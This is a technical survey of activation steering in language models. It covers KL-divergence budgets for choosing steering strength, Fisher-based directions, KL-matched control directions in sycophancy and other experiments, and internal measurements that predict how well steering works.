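The proof guarantees the KL bound for every input only if $c$ and $L$ are upper limits for every activation. Azizi and colleagues instead estimate them from 50 activations, using the median for $c$ and the 95th percentile for $L$, so about half of the 50 have a larger $c$ than the formula uses. Where the logits respond twice as strongly as at the median, the bound rises to about 0.004 nats, four times the budget. The actual KL there may still be below 0.001 nats, since the bound is loose when the model is nearly certain of the next token, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The proof also requires an upper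 limit on curvature along the whole path from the unsteered activation to the steered one, but they measure it only at the unsteered activation.

Using the largest of the 50 values would be safer, but it would not be a guarantee. If new activations came from the same distribution as the calibration set, each would have about a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding the largest $c$. An answer of 1,543 tokens, the average length for one of the steered models, would exceed it at about 30 positions. Steering also changes the text, so it may produce activations unlike any in the calibration set.

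The KL budget applies to the model's raw predictions, but the experiments sample at a temperature of 0.7, which multiplies every logit change by 1.43 and roughly doubles the bound. Even if every prediction stayed within 0.001 nats, the total over 1,543 tokens could reach 1.5 nats, which allows the frequency of a behaviour to change by up to 88 percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that the formula can find a usable strength. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it gave a strength of 0.275. Steering at that strength cut the average length of solutions to a set of competition mathematics problems from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. When Azizi and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 0.5, accuracy began to fall at strengths close to the computed value and had dropped significantly by 0.5.

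That match depends on choosing 0.001 nats as the budget. Without curvature, the strength grows with the square root of the budget, so 0.0033 nats, which was just as reasonable beforehand, would have given a strength of 0.5. The sweep supports 0.001 nats for this model and these problems, but other models could need a different budget.

### Steering directions that need less KL

Researchers can also use $F$ to help choose the steering direction. In the two-dimensional model, suppose the score gradient is $(1, 1)$. Adding $(0.1, 0.1)$, a step along the gradient, raises the score by 0.2 and produces a KL of 0.025 nats. Adding $(0.04, 0.16)$ raises the score by the same amount but produces a KL of 0.016 nats, because it moves the activation mostly along the second axis, to which the predictions are less sensitive.

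In general, the step $u$ with the least KL for a given change in score is the one for which $Fu$ is proportional to $g$. When $F$ is invertible, that means

$$u = \frac{\Delta s}{g^\top F^{-1} g}\,F^{-1}g$$

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version for the final layer that also covers strong steering. It starts from a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates that detects a concept, and looks for the activation that reaches a given probe value with the least forward KL. Adding the probe's weights to the model's average token vector, the mean of the unembedding's token vectors weighted by each token's probability, leads to that activation, while adding them to the activation itself generally doesn't. One example steers Gemma-3-4B from "maintain" towards "maintains" in a sentence ending in "build and". Adding the weights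 to the activation shifts a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while the paper's method moves probability directly between the verb forms.

Researchers usually steer earlier layers, where computing $F$ requires the Jacobian. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes $F$ at these layers and uses it to correct the steering direction. Many directions barely affect the output, which makes $F$ close to singular, so the method adds a small constant to its diagonal. The corrected direction can move very slowly towards the concept, so the method also fixes the direction's component along the score gradient and uses $F$ only to choose the rest.

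Wang and colleagues test this on three verb changes, such as "run" to "runs", in ordinary web text. They steer with each method until the new form has 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the verb forms' combined probability. At each target, they remove the verb forms from the prediction, rescale the other tokens to sum to 1 and compute the KL between the steered and unsteered versions. They call this off-target KL, but they measure it on the steered prediction itself, not on neutral text. The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's value to FishBack's, so numbers above 1 favour FishBack.

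| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Lowest and highest of five existing methods | 1.42–6.52 | 2.20–3.50 | 1.77–3.61 |
| FishBack's procedure without the correction from $F$ | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best existing method, chosen case by case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack's advantage is uneven. On GPT-2 Small, it had the lower value in 69% of its comparisons with contrastive activation addition. Each comparison includes only cases where both methods reached the target, and the method with the ratio of 6.52, which builds its vector from a single pair of prompts, reached only 13% of targets at the earliest layer tested.

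The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers. FishBack's advantage almost disappears about three quarters of the way through these models. On Llama-3-8B, FishBack did significantly better in 15 of 17 comparisons at layer 8, 10 of 18 at layer 16 and 1 of 18 at layer 24. On Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 15 of 18 at the earliest layer tested to 2 of 18 at the deepest. GPT-2 Small showed no such decline.

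Wang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to $F$ becoming more even, so that the ratio $r$ of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue falls. They prove that correcting the direction can reduce KL by a factor of at most $(r+1)^2/4r$. For eigenvalues of 4 and 1, this limit is 1.56, which is exactly the reduction in the example with gradient $(1, 1)$. However, the measured ratios are far too large for this to explain the decline. At Qwen3-8B's deepest tested layer, $r$ is about 2,900, which would allow a more than 700-fold reduction. On Llama-3-8B, $r$ falls only from about 4,000 at layer 16 to 3,900 at layer 24, while the advantage almost disappears.

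Their other explanation, that the saving depends on the score gradient's direction relative to $F$, fits better. If the gradient lies along one of $F$'s own axes, as $(0, 1)$ does in the first example, the correction saves nothing, however uneven $F$ is. At the deepest layers tested, the saving in individual cases correlated with a measure of the gradient's direction relative to $F$, at 0.50 on Llama-3-8B and 0.62 on Qwen3-8B. At the earliest layers there was almost no correlation.

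### Where the quadratic approximation ends

If steering raises only the logit of a token with a probability of 1%, the variance per unit of strength is $0.01 \times 0.99$. For a budget of 0.001 nats, the quadratic formula gives a logit increase of 0.45, and the actual KL is 0.0012 nats, close to the target. For a budget of 0.1 nats, the formula gives an increase of 4.49, but the actual KL is 0.59 nats, nearly six times the budget. At this strength, the linear formula for the score predicts a token probability of 5.4%, but the actual probability is 47%.

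This error is dangerous for rare behaviours because the formula sets the strength much too high. For common tokens, the formula can set it too low. If the token starts with a probability of 50%, raising its logit by 5 produces a KL of 1.8 nats, while the formula predicts 3.1.

The best direction can remain accurate at longer steps than the KL value. Wang and colleagues checked this in a small synthetic model where they could compute the exact answer. Their typical steps were between 82 and 1,183 times as long as the longest step for which their proof guarantees an accurate KL value, but the direction from $F$ still had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the exact best one. In real language models, the direction may become inaccurate at shorter steps.

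*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the same quadratic law for the loss of predictive accuracy, in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, the increase in cross-entropy on the training data equals the average forward KL. The proof covers only strengths close to zero. In experiments with real language models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths.

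KL levels off as $\alpha$ grows because a transformer normalises the activation, rescaling it to a standard size, just before the final linear map. Once $\alpha v$ is much larger than everything else in the activation, the rescaled result is almost the same for every prompt, and increasing $\alpha$ hardly changes it. A wide range of strengths can then give nearly the same KL, and a high enough KL target may be unreachable at any strength.

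The linear formula for the score also fails, because it can't reproduce how most target tokens' probabilities rise with strength and then fall. In the simplified model, the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than those of target tokens. The peaks also move with the prompt, so no single strength is best for every input. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* recommends first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that most expresses the concept while keeping cross-entropy within a limit. This search still requires measuring the behaviour.

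### KL as a penalty

A researcher can also optimise a vector for a reward $R$ minus $\lambda$ times the reverse KL, instead of fixing the KL in advance. If steering could produce any output distribution, the best one would be found by multiplying each response's unsteered probability by $e^{R/\lambda}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, if one response scores 2 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's would be 7.4 times as large as before steering. Steering vectors can produce only some distributions, so they can usually only approximate the best one.

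Entesari and colleagues optimise their position-by-position vectors for each prompt, using a reward model's scores of sampled responses. The gradient of the whole-output KL is hard to estimate because the vectors also affect later predictions indirectly, so they use the quadratic formula instead. They compute $F$ from the unsteered model's first few responses, keep it fixed and penalise $\tfrac{1}{2}u_t^\top F_t u_t$ at each position $t$, where $u_t$ is the vector added there. They prove that the gradient of this penalty matches that of the full KL for sufficiently small vectors.

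The comparison of penalties used 100 prompts and a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The reward is that of the best response found during the search. The KL figure is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ summed over positions in text generated by the unsteered model.

| Penalty | Best reward | KL on unsteered text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Fisher substitute | 9.60 | 47.5 |
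| Squared length of the vectors | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| No steering, best of 256 responses | 8.89 | not applicable |

The substitute did better than the direct KL penalty on both measures. In a separate run on 500 prompts, it again produced a higher reward, 9.26 against 8.35. Noise in the direct penalty's gradient is a plausible reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Results at single settings also don't show the best trade-off each penalty could achieve.

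In the same run, Entesari and colleagues tried two versions of the substitute that should track the true KL gradient more closely. One recomputed $F$ on steered text, and the other also used the steered predictions. They achieved rewards of 9.06 and 8.92, slightly below that of the fixed version.

The KL column applies the reverse formula to the unsteered model's text, a crossed pairing, so it misses most changes that follow openings only the steered model tends to write. Even if 47.5 nats were the true KL divergence, it would be far too large for the guarantee to limit any change in behaviour.

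The same reward model guided the search and produced the scores in the reward column, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that model's errors. The column also reports only the best of 256 responses, so it is weak evidence of what the steered model typically writes.

### Training that lowers or raises KL

An older approach changes the model's weights instead of the steering vector. KL-then-steer, which Stickland and colleagues introduced in 2024, first trains the model so that steering has little effect on harmless prompts. On those prompts, the training minimises the KL between the steered model and the original unsteered one. The researcher then steers the retrained model. This targets side effects directly, but the objective covers only the training prompts.

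When a vector is trained to raise KL, for instance to find out what a layer can change, the objective needs a second term to keep the text readable. With strong steering, the easiest way to reach a very high KL is to produce tokens that the unsteered model would almost never write, and most such text is gibberish. For a weak vector of fixed length, the KL objective alone selects the direction with the largest $v^\top F v$, which in the first two-dimensional example is the axis that doesn't affect the score.

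The cross-entropy of the steered text under the unsteered model is a poor choice for the second term, even though it is high for gibberish. Reverse KL equals this cross-entropy minus the entropy of the steered model's output, so subtracting the cross-entropy at equal weight leaves only a reward for low entropy, which a model can maximise by repeating one token forever. At a lower weight, the objective still rewards unlikely text. A fluency score from a judge model avoids this cancellation, but training may then produce a vector that exploits the judge's mistakes.

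## Experiments comparing directions at equal KL

Vectors with the same KL divergence can have very different effects on behaviour, so KL does not determine how steering changes behaviour. Luo and colleagues gave 960 control directions the same off-target KL, and the directions' effects on one behaviour score ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending largely on the angle between each direction and the steering vector. It is less clear how much a random direction changes behaviour at equal KL. Its average effect was about a quarter of the steering vector's in that experiment and about 3% in another.

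### Effects at a single KL

Luo and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to build a steering vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. In their first experiment, they scored it on 128 questions by the logit difference between two fixed answers, without free generation. They drew 320 controls from each of three families: random directions from the whole activation space, random directions from its eight main dimensions, and sign-scrambled vectors.

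The researchers used only neutral prompts to set each direction's steering strength so that its off-target KL was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. They therefore could not tune the strengths to the behaviour score. They also fixed their success criteria before seeing the results.

The steering vector raised the score by 4.23 logits, and its exact reverse lowered it by 3.90. Random directions from the whole space raised it by 1.12 on average, which is 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. The table groups controls from all three families by their cosine similarity to the steering vector, and its bins cover 846 of the 960.

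| Cosine with the steering vector | Controls | Mean change in score (logits) | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | +1.09 | +26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | +1.23 | +29% |
| +0.12 | 53 | +2.31 | +54% |
| +0.30 | 82 | +3.07 | +73% |
| +0.49 | 63 | +3.60 | +85% |
| +0.69 | 55 | +3.84 | +91% |
| +0.90 | 26 | +4.13 | +97% |

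The effect rises steeply when a direction's cosine with the steering vector is near 0 and levels off as the cosine approaches 1. A direction with a cosine of 0.30 has only 9% of its squared length along the steering vector, yet it produces 73% of the steering vector's effect. A steering vector that has a larger effect than random directions therefore isn't necessarily the only direction that works, or even one of a few.

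Matching directions at equal KL can produce some of this flattening by itself. Suppose the steering vector produces nine times as much KL as a perpendicular vector of the same length, and that only the component along the steering vector changes the score. A direction with a cosine of 0.30 would then reach the same KL at 2.3 times the steering vector's strength, so its effect would be 0.30 × 2.3, or 69% of the steering vector's. At a cosine of 0.49, the effect would be 86%. Both figures are close to the measured ones. But the calculation also gives −86% at a cosine of −0.49, where the measured effect is only −17%, so something else must be raising the score.

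The random directions support the same conclusion, because their average score change of 1.12 logits must come mostly from a response that is the same for a direction and its reverse, such as a general drift towards one answer when something disturbs the model. A random draw is as likely to produce a direction as its reverse, so if the score changed in proportion to the added vector, the opposite effects would cancel and the average would be close to zero.

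The steering vector has an effect of 4.23 logits and its reverse has an effect of −3.90, so the part they share is half the sum, or 0.17 logits. This is well below 26.5% of the steering vector's effect, so subtracting the random average to correct for general disturbance would remove too much.

The Spearman rank correlation between cosine and effect is 0.94 among the sign-scrambled controls and 0.84 among the controls from the eight main dimensions. Luo and colleagues reconstructed the cosines after the experiment rather than assigning them. The table also pools families that differ in other ways, and it covers only one behaviour and one layer of one model.

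### Why scrambled controls can resemble the original

If every contrast pair had the same difference $d$, averaging the differences with random signs would still give a multiple of $d$. With 100 pairs, this average would typically be about a tenth as long as the original steering vector. KL matching would then raise its strength about tenfold, and the "control" would be the original steering vector or its reverse.

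Real pairs differ from one another, and Luo and colleagues derive how much similarity to expect. Let $u$ be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and $d_i$ the difference for pair $i$. The scrambled vector's component along $u$ has a typical size of $\mathrm{rms}(d_i^\top u)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. Its total length is close to $\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate standard deviation of the cosine:

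$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i^\top u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)}$$

The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more pairs does not make the scrambled vectors less similar to the original. In this experiment $A$ was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58.

| Control family | Standard deviation of cosine | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect (logits) | Controls exceeding the steering vector |
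|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation space | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Eight main dimensions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-scrambled | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Luo and colleagues then simulated scrambled vectors for 21 combinations of Qwen model, layer and set of training pairs. The standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

In the sycophancy pairs, the wanted answer always begins with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes". Each pair's activation difference therefore includes the difference between those two words, which probably makes the differences more alike across pairs and raises $A$.

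The four scrambled controls that had a larger effect than the steering vector had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93. Controls with cosines around 0.9 average 97% of its effect, so ordinary variation is enough to put a few of them above it. These four results show that near copies of the steering vector work about as well as the original, but they provide little evidence about unrelated directions.

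The statistical test can still be valid when the controls include many near copies. Its p-value depends on the assumption that either orientation of a pair would be equally likely if the labels carried no meaning, and such controls can meet that assumption.

### The failed gates

Luo and colleagues required the steering vector to exceed each control family in both its mean effect and its effect on the questions where it did worst. They set the significance threshold at 0.01 after Holm's correction for testing three families.

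The steering vector's mean effect passed the test against both families of random directions but failed against the scrambled controls. Four of the 320 scrambled controls had a higher mean effect than the steering vector, which gave a p-value of 5/321, or 0.0156; it would have passed if only two had been higher.

Luo and colleagues' second measure was the seventh-lowest of the 128 changes in score, roughly the fifth percentile. For the steering vector this was −1.50 logits, meaning that it lowered the score by at least 1.50 logits on seven questions. The vector failed this test against all three families of comparison directions. The corrected p-values imply that 310 of the 320 random directions from the whole space had a seventh-lowest change at least as high. The vector produced a large average gain but also substantial losses on some questions, which most random directions avoided. Luo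 and colleagues had not established how reliably this test detects a specific effect, so they do not treat the failure as evidence that there is none.

In a later experiment with 512 questions and 999 controls per family, a vector for continuing English text in French met the combined requirement in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic met it in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three positive results holds in a sensitivity analysis that allows the orientations to depart slightly from being equally likely.

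### New questions and correct users

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, using 512 examples to build vectors and 1,024 to test them. In Qwen, the steering vector raised the margin between the right and wrong answers by 0.37, and the reversed vector lowered the margin by 0.90. The steering vector had no reliable effect on the margin in DeepSeek and lowered it by 0.13 in Gemma-3-27B. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three models, and none met the combined requirement.

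Accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the wrong one, so the margin can grow on every question without changing any answer. In another of their experiments, the score shift from trained steering directions in Qwen2.5-7B grew from roughly 4 to 12 as strength increased, but answers rarely flipped. The only setting that flipped enough answers to meet the experiment's minimum had a KL of 64.7 nats.

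A higher score on sycophancy questions can also be misleading when the user is always wrong, because a vector that makes the model contradict everyone looks the same as one that makes it more truthful. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They scored Qwen and DeepSeek in two ways, using complete answer choices and the average log probability of correct and incorrect continuations.

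All four combinations of model and score improved when the user was wrong. In three of them, the score for the correct answer fell by 0.13 to 0.29 when the user was right, more than the allowed loss of 0.10. This suggests that the vector made the models more likely to disagree with the user, whether or not the user was right. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with attempts to repair reasoning, which often push the model towards one label on all questions.

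The exception was Qwen with complete answer choices, where the score was higher. But the number of right answers it gave to users who were wrong fell from 51 to 50 out of 64, and the number it gave to users who were correct stayed at 63.

### Human ratings of free text

Luo and colleagues also tested free generation on the same 64 facts. Three people rated 1,368 responses from the two models. The models wrote 768 of these without steering, with the vector or with its reverse, and the other 600 under control directions. All three raters agreed on whether each response stated the correct fact.

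| Model | Change in correct-fact rate, wrong user | Change in correct-fact rate, correct user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 points | 0.0 points | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 points | +3.1 points | Pass |

DeepSeek failed the mirror test on both forced scores but passed it in free text, while Qwen passed on one forced score but failed in free text. Anyone using the answer-choice score to choose between the two models would have picked Qwen, whose free text hardly changed. The sample is small, and nearly all responses hit the 64-token limit, so longer answers might give different results.

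Luo and colleagues also had Gemma-3-27B judge 246,528 responses, enough to cover every control direction. The judge's macro-F1 against the human ratings was 0.56, below the 0.80 they had required. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it across categories with equal weight, so a judge can't score well by recognising only the common ones. This judge's F1 was zero in at least one of the main categories.

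The judge labelled 77% of Qwen's responses under the steering vector as good in all respects, compared with a median of 81% under the KL-matched control directions. For DeepSeek, the figures were 86% and about 90%. However, the labels are too unreliable to establish whether the steering vector did worse than the controls in free text.

### Controls with almost no average effect

*How Far Can You Steer?* is broader, testing seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It fixes the layer and strength for each behaviour using one set of questions, then compares 109 of these settings with control directions on new questions. The score is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, divided by the combined probability of the two options.

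At each setting, the experiment draws 20 random directions and adjusts each one's strength to bring its next-token KL within 10% of the steering vector's, measured on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. 94.7% of the directions met this tolerance. In the table, a gain is a change in the intended direction.

| Model | Settings | Mean gain, steering vector | Mean gain, KL-matched controls | Settings where the steering vector exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
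|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 0.168 | 0.014 | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.088 | 0.000 | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 0.163 | 0.001 | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 0.081 | 0.001 | 83.3% |

Across all 109 settings, the controls average a gain of about 0.003, against 0.124 for the steering vectors. Individual random directions can still have effects that cancel out in the average. The percentages in the last column imply that at least one random direction did as well as or better than the steering vector in 17 settings.

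Matching the controls to the steering vector by KL was a stricter test than matching them by length. The steering vector exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile in 84% of settings at equal KL and about 96% at equal length. This is probably because a random vector of the same length disturbs the predictions less, so it needs a higher strength to match the steering vector's KL. Label-shuffled controls, which resemble the sign-scrambled ones, were stricter still, at 72.5%, which fits the finding that some of them are close to the original vector.

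### Why the random averages differ

Much of the gap between 3% and 26.5% is probably due to how *How Far Can You Steer?* averages its results. It steers each behaviour both up and down, and counts a fall in the score as a gain when steering down. If any disturbance raised the score by 0.03, random directions would appear to gain 0.03 in the upward settings and lose 0.03 in the downward ones, so the overall average would be close to zero. Luo and colleagues count every rise as positive, so a general drift in the score remains in their average. Separate averages for upward and downward settings would show whether the same drift exists in both experiments.

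Other experiments show how much this choice can matter. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) steers a model's verdicts on whether answers are correct, at strengths from −1 to 1, and reports the slope. A drift that is the same at opposite strengths does not affect this slope. The steering vector changed the logit difference by 2.39 per unit of strength, while matched random directions changed it by 0.0001. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) averages the absolute size of the change in a moral reasoning task, so positive and negative changes cannot cancel. Two random vectors produced average changes of 0.78 and 0.64 logits, compared with 1.72 for the learned direction.

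Scoring in probabilities rather than logits could also raise or lower the random share. Luo and colleagues' average changes are 4.23 logits for the steering vector and 1.12 for random directions, which makes the random share 26%. If the two answers start out equally likely, these changes raise the wanted answer's probability by 49 and 25 percentage points, so the random share is 52%. If the wanted answer starts at 1.8%, they raise it by 54 and 3.5 points, and the random share is 6.5%.

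The wording of the answers may also contribute. *How Far Can You Steer?* scores each answer by its meaning, whichever letter it has, so a general drift towards "A" raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others. If Luo and colleagues' test questions are like their training pairs, where "No" is always the wanted answer, a drift towards "No" would raise the score on all of them.

Two studies of whether models can detect vectors added to their activations describe such drifts, but in opposite directions. *Introspection or confusion?* argues that if a model strongly favours "No", any disturbance brings the logit difference closer to zero and eventually produces some "Yes" answers. In control questions from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), steering favoured "no" over "yes" in both Qwen and Llama models. The direction of the drift seems to depend on the model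 and the question.

Steering vectors can also encode the letter that labels an answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* builds vectors from questions about social norms in which A, B and C mean taboo, normal and expected, then reassigns the letters. Under all five new assignments, steering favoured the letter that had originally marked the wanted answer more than it favoured the wanted meaning. Under one, the score for the old letter rose by 3.07 while the score for the wanted meaning fell by 0.97.

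The KL budgets are less likely to explain the gap. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the budget varies because each setting's controls match the KL of its steering vector. For weak steering, a directional effect grows in proportion to the square root of KL, while a drift shared by a vector and its reverse grows in proportion to KL itself. A budget 100 times smaller could therefore reduce the random share from 26.5% to about 3%. But the paper's steering strengths do not look that weak. At the settings that allow a three-point loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks, steering increased perplexity on encyclopedia text by 6.6% on average, or about 0.06 nats of cross-entropy per token. This suggests a KL of the same order as the 0.1 nats that Luo and colleagues used.

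### Probing and steering at a fixed KL

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares probe directions with steering vectors at equal KL. Probe directions detect a concept, and researchers often reuse them for steering. The experiments cover truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

The study tests a range of directions between a probe and the difference in means, $\Delta\mu$, which is the steering vector of contrastive activation addition:

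$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula gives less weight to dimensions in which those examples vary widely, which makes the two classes easier to separate. When $\lambda$ is very large, the direction is $\Delta\mu$. The study reports $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension.

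For each model and concept, the KL budget is the KL divergence that steering with $\Delta\mu$ produces at one fixed strength, measured at the next token after 200 neutral sentences. The budgets for truthfulness and sentiment were between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. The study estimates every other direction's effect at the same KL from measurements at six strengths.

Detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$ in all six combinations of model and concept. The direction there scored a random example with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for $\Delta\mu$. Steering was most effective between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is closer to $\Delta\mu$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$ at the same KL, because its cosine with $\Delta\mu$ was low and the KL budget did not allow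 enough extra strength to compensate.

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. But the probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and an unfinished sentence about the experience. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The finding that the best directions for probing and steering differ was more robust. It held with matched texts and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering direction also stayed at $3\tau$ or beyond when the KL budget varied between a quarter and four times its original value.

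In the study, vectors also lost some of their steering effect when transferred between models through a linear map. At the receiving model's usual KL budget, a transferred $\Delta\mu$ had 44% to 93% of the effect of that model's own $\Delta\mu$.

A further experiment compares $\Delta\mu$ with a random direction in free-form answers to factual questions, at a KL of 0.0012 to 0.0018 nats. The steering was meant to make the models say they didn't know instead of giving a wrong answer. Among questions where the models' wrong answers varied from sample to sample, $\Delta\mu$ raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. In Qwen, the random direction thus had 30% of the effect of $\Delta\mu$, even though the KL was more than 50 times smaller than in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

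The study's choice of questions helps explain why random directions had an effect. The model had answered each question wrongly before steering, so its rate of "I don't know" started at zero and could only rise. Many of its answers were also nearly tied with alternatives, so a small disturbance could change the greedy choice. A random direction's share of the effect therefore depends on the questions and the score as well as the KL.

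### What equal KL leaves unequal

Matching directions on KL is usually practical. In a gridworld, a simple navigation task, *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses the Fisher formula to compute the strength at which each direction should reach a target KL of 0.1, and the measured KL stays close to that target. Once the directions have equal KL, a steering vector can't outperform the others merely because it changes predictions more on the prompts used for matching.

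A vector matched to a control by KL on neutral text can still disturb the test questions far more than the control does. Suppose two vectors each have a KL of 0.1 nats on neutral text, but on the test questions one has 0.1 and the other 0.9. Under weak steering, the second vector has three times the effect on the score, even if both are equally efficient at turning KL on those questions into a change in behaviour. A vector built from two-option questions may well disrupt other two-option questions especially strongly, whatever behaviour they concern. Matching KL on such questions, as *How Far Can You Steer?* does with prompts about other behaviours, reduces this problem but may not remove it.

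*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* warns of this problem, and one of its own experiments is an example. That experiment rotates the activation towards a vector instead of adding the vector, and the amount of rotation depends on how the activation is already oriented. For sentiment in Llama, the rotation towards the direction at $10\tau$ averaged 3% of its full setting on neutral sentences and 32% on the reviews. Matching KL on the neutral sentences therefore allowed a much larger intervention on the task. Plain addition can have the same problem, since the KL a vector produces also depends on the text.

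Two directions compared at one KL budget could also rank differently at a higher one. Luo and colleagues confirmed that KL grew with the square of the steering strength, but the behavioural effect per square root of KL changed as the strength increased.

Even when two vectors also have equal KL on the test questions, the score may measure the wrong behaviour. One vector might make a model disagree with every user, while another makes it correct only mistaken users. Both can have the same KL on all the prompts and the same score whenever the user is wrong. Luo and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using prompts where the user was right, and matching KL could not have done this at any budget.

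## Studies of whether internal measurements predict steering success

Some internal measurements predict how well steering works, but each has done so only for particular models, tasks and scores. In the best result for free text scored by a judge, measurements taken during generation accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Another measurement clearly separated concept-based interventions from random ones on one dataset but barely did on another. Predictions made before any steering are weaker, though still better than the simple checks researchers usually rely on.

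### Predicting a judge model's scores

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, tested whether measurements inside the model could replace a judge. They steered two sizes of Gemma 2 towards nine concepts, including London, anger and weddings, while the model continued the words "I think" for 30 tokens. For each concept, they built one vector by contrastive activation addition and took another from a sparse autoencoder. They either added the vector or rotated the activation towards it without changing the activation's length. They tested each combination at 16 steering strengths, for a total of 1,152 conditions.

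Two judge models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how strongly each text expressed the concept and how coherent it was. The final score is the product of the two ratings, so a text scores high only if it is coherent and expresses the concept.

The first internal measurement is the branching factor, which is the exponential of the entropy of the next-token distribution. It is computed over the most probable tokens and averaged over the output. The branching factor is 8 if the model divides its probability evenly among eight tokens, and close to 1 if it puts almost all its probability on one. A rise may mean that steering made tokens related to the concept more likely, or only that it flattened the distribution.

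The second measurement uses KL to distinguish these cases. Jafari and colleagues pass the steering vector itself through the unembedding, which gives a distribution $q$ over the tokens that the vector favours. They do the same with the activation before steering, which gives $p$, and after steering, which gives $\hat p$. The measurement is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,q)$$

This measure is positive when steering moves the activation's distribution closer to the vector's distribution and negative when steering moves it further away. The usual KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions doesn't show this direction, because it compares those two distributions with each other and not with the vector's.

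This KL also comes from an intermediate activation, not from the model's output. The published examples measure it at layer 12, where the steering takes place, so it depends only on the activation and the intervention. It can therefore be large even if later layers cancel most of the effect.

In one pair of examples, Jafari and colleagues steered the larger model towards Christianity by rotation and by addition. The branching factors were almost identical, but only rotation moved the activation's distribution closer to the vector's. Rotation scored 0.22 and addition 0.11. They chose this pair as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often the KL measurement predicts which method steers better.

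The third measurement is the largest attention weight in the layer just after the intervention. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current position, so a low maximum means that no single token contributes much. This maximum correlated with the judges' coherence scores at 0.71 and 0.72. Jafari and colleagues found no comparable correlation in later layers.

To predict the final scores, they summarised each measurement over the 30 tokens using statistics such as its mean, range and variance. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 70% of the conditions. On the remaining 30%, its $R^2$ (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) was 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.54 for Gemini. The main text lists only strength, branching factor and KL as inputs, but the appendix implies that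 the attention measurements were also included.

Very strong steering usually ruins the text, whatever the vector, so the strength input alone might predict much of the score. Jafari and colleagues report no regression that uses only strength. They also don't say whether they kept whole concepts out of the training data, so the forest may have learned how particular concepts respond. Since the statistics cover the whole output, the method could remove the need for a judge, but the text would still have to be generated.

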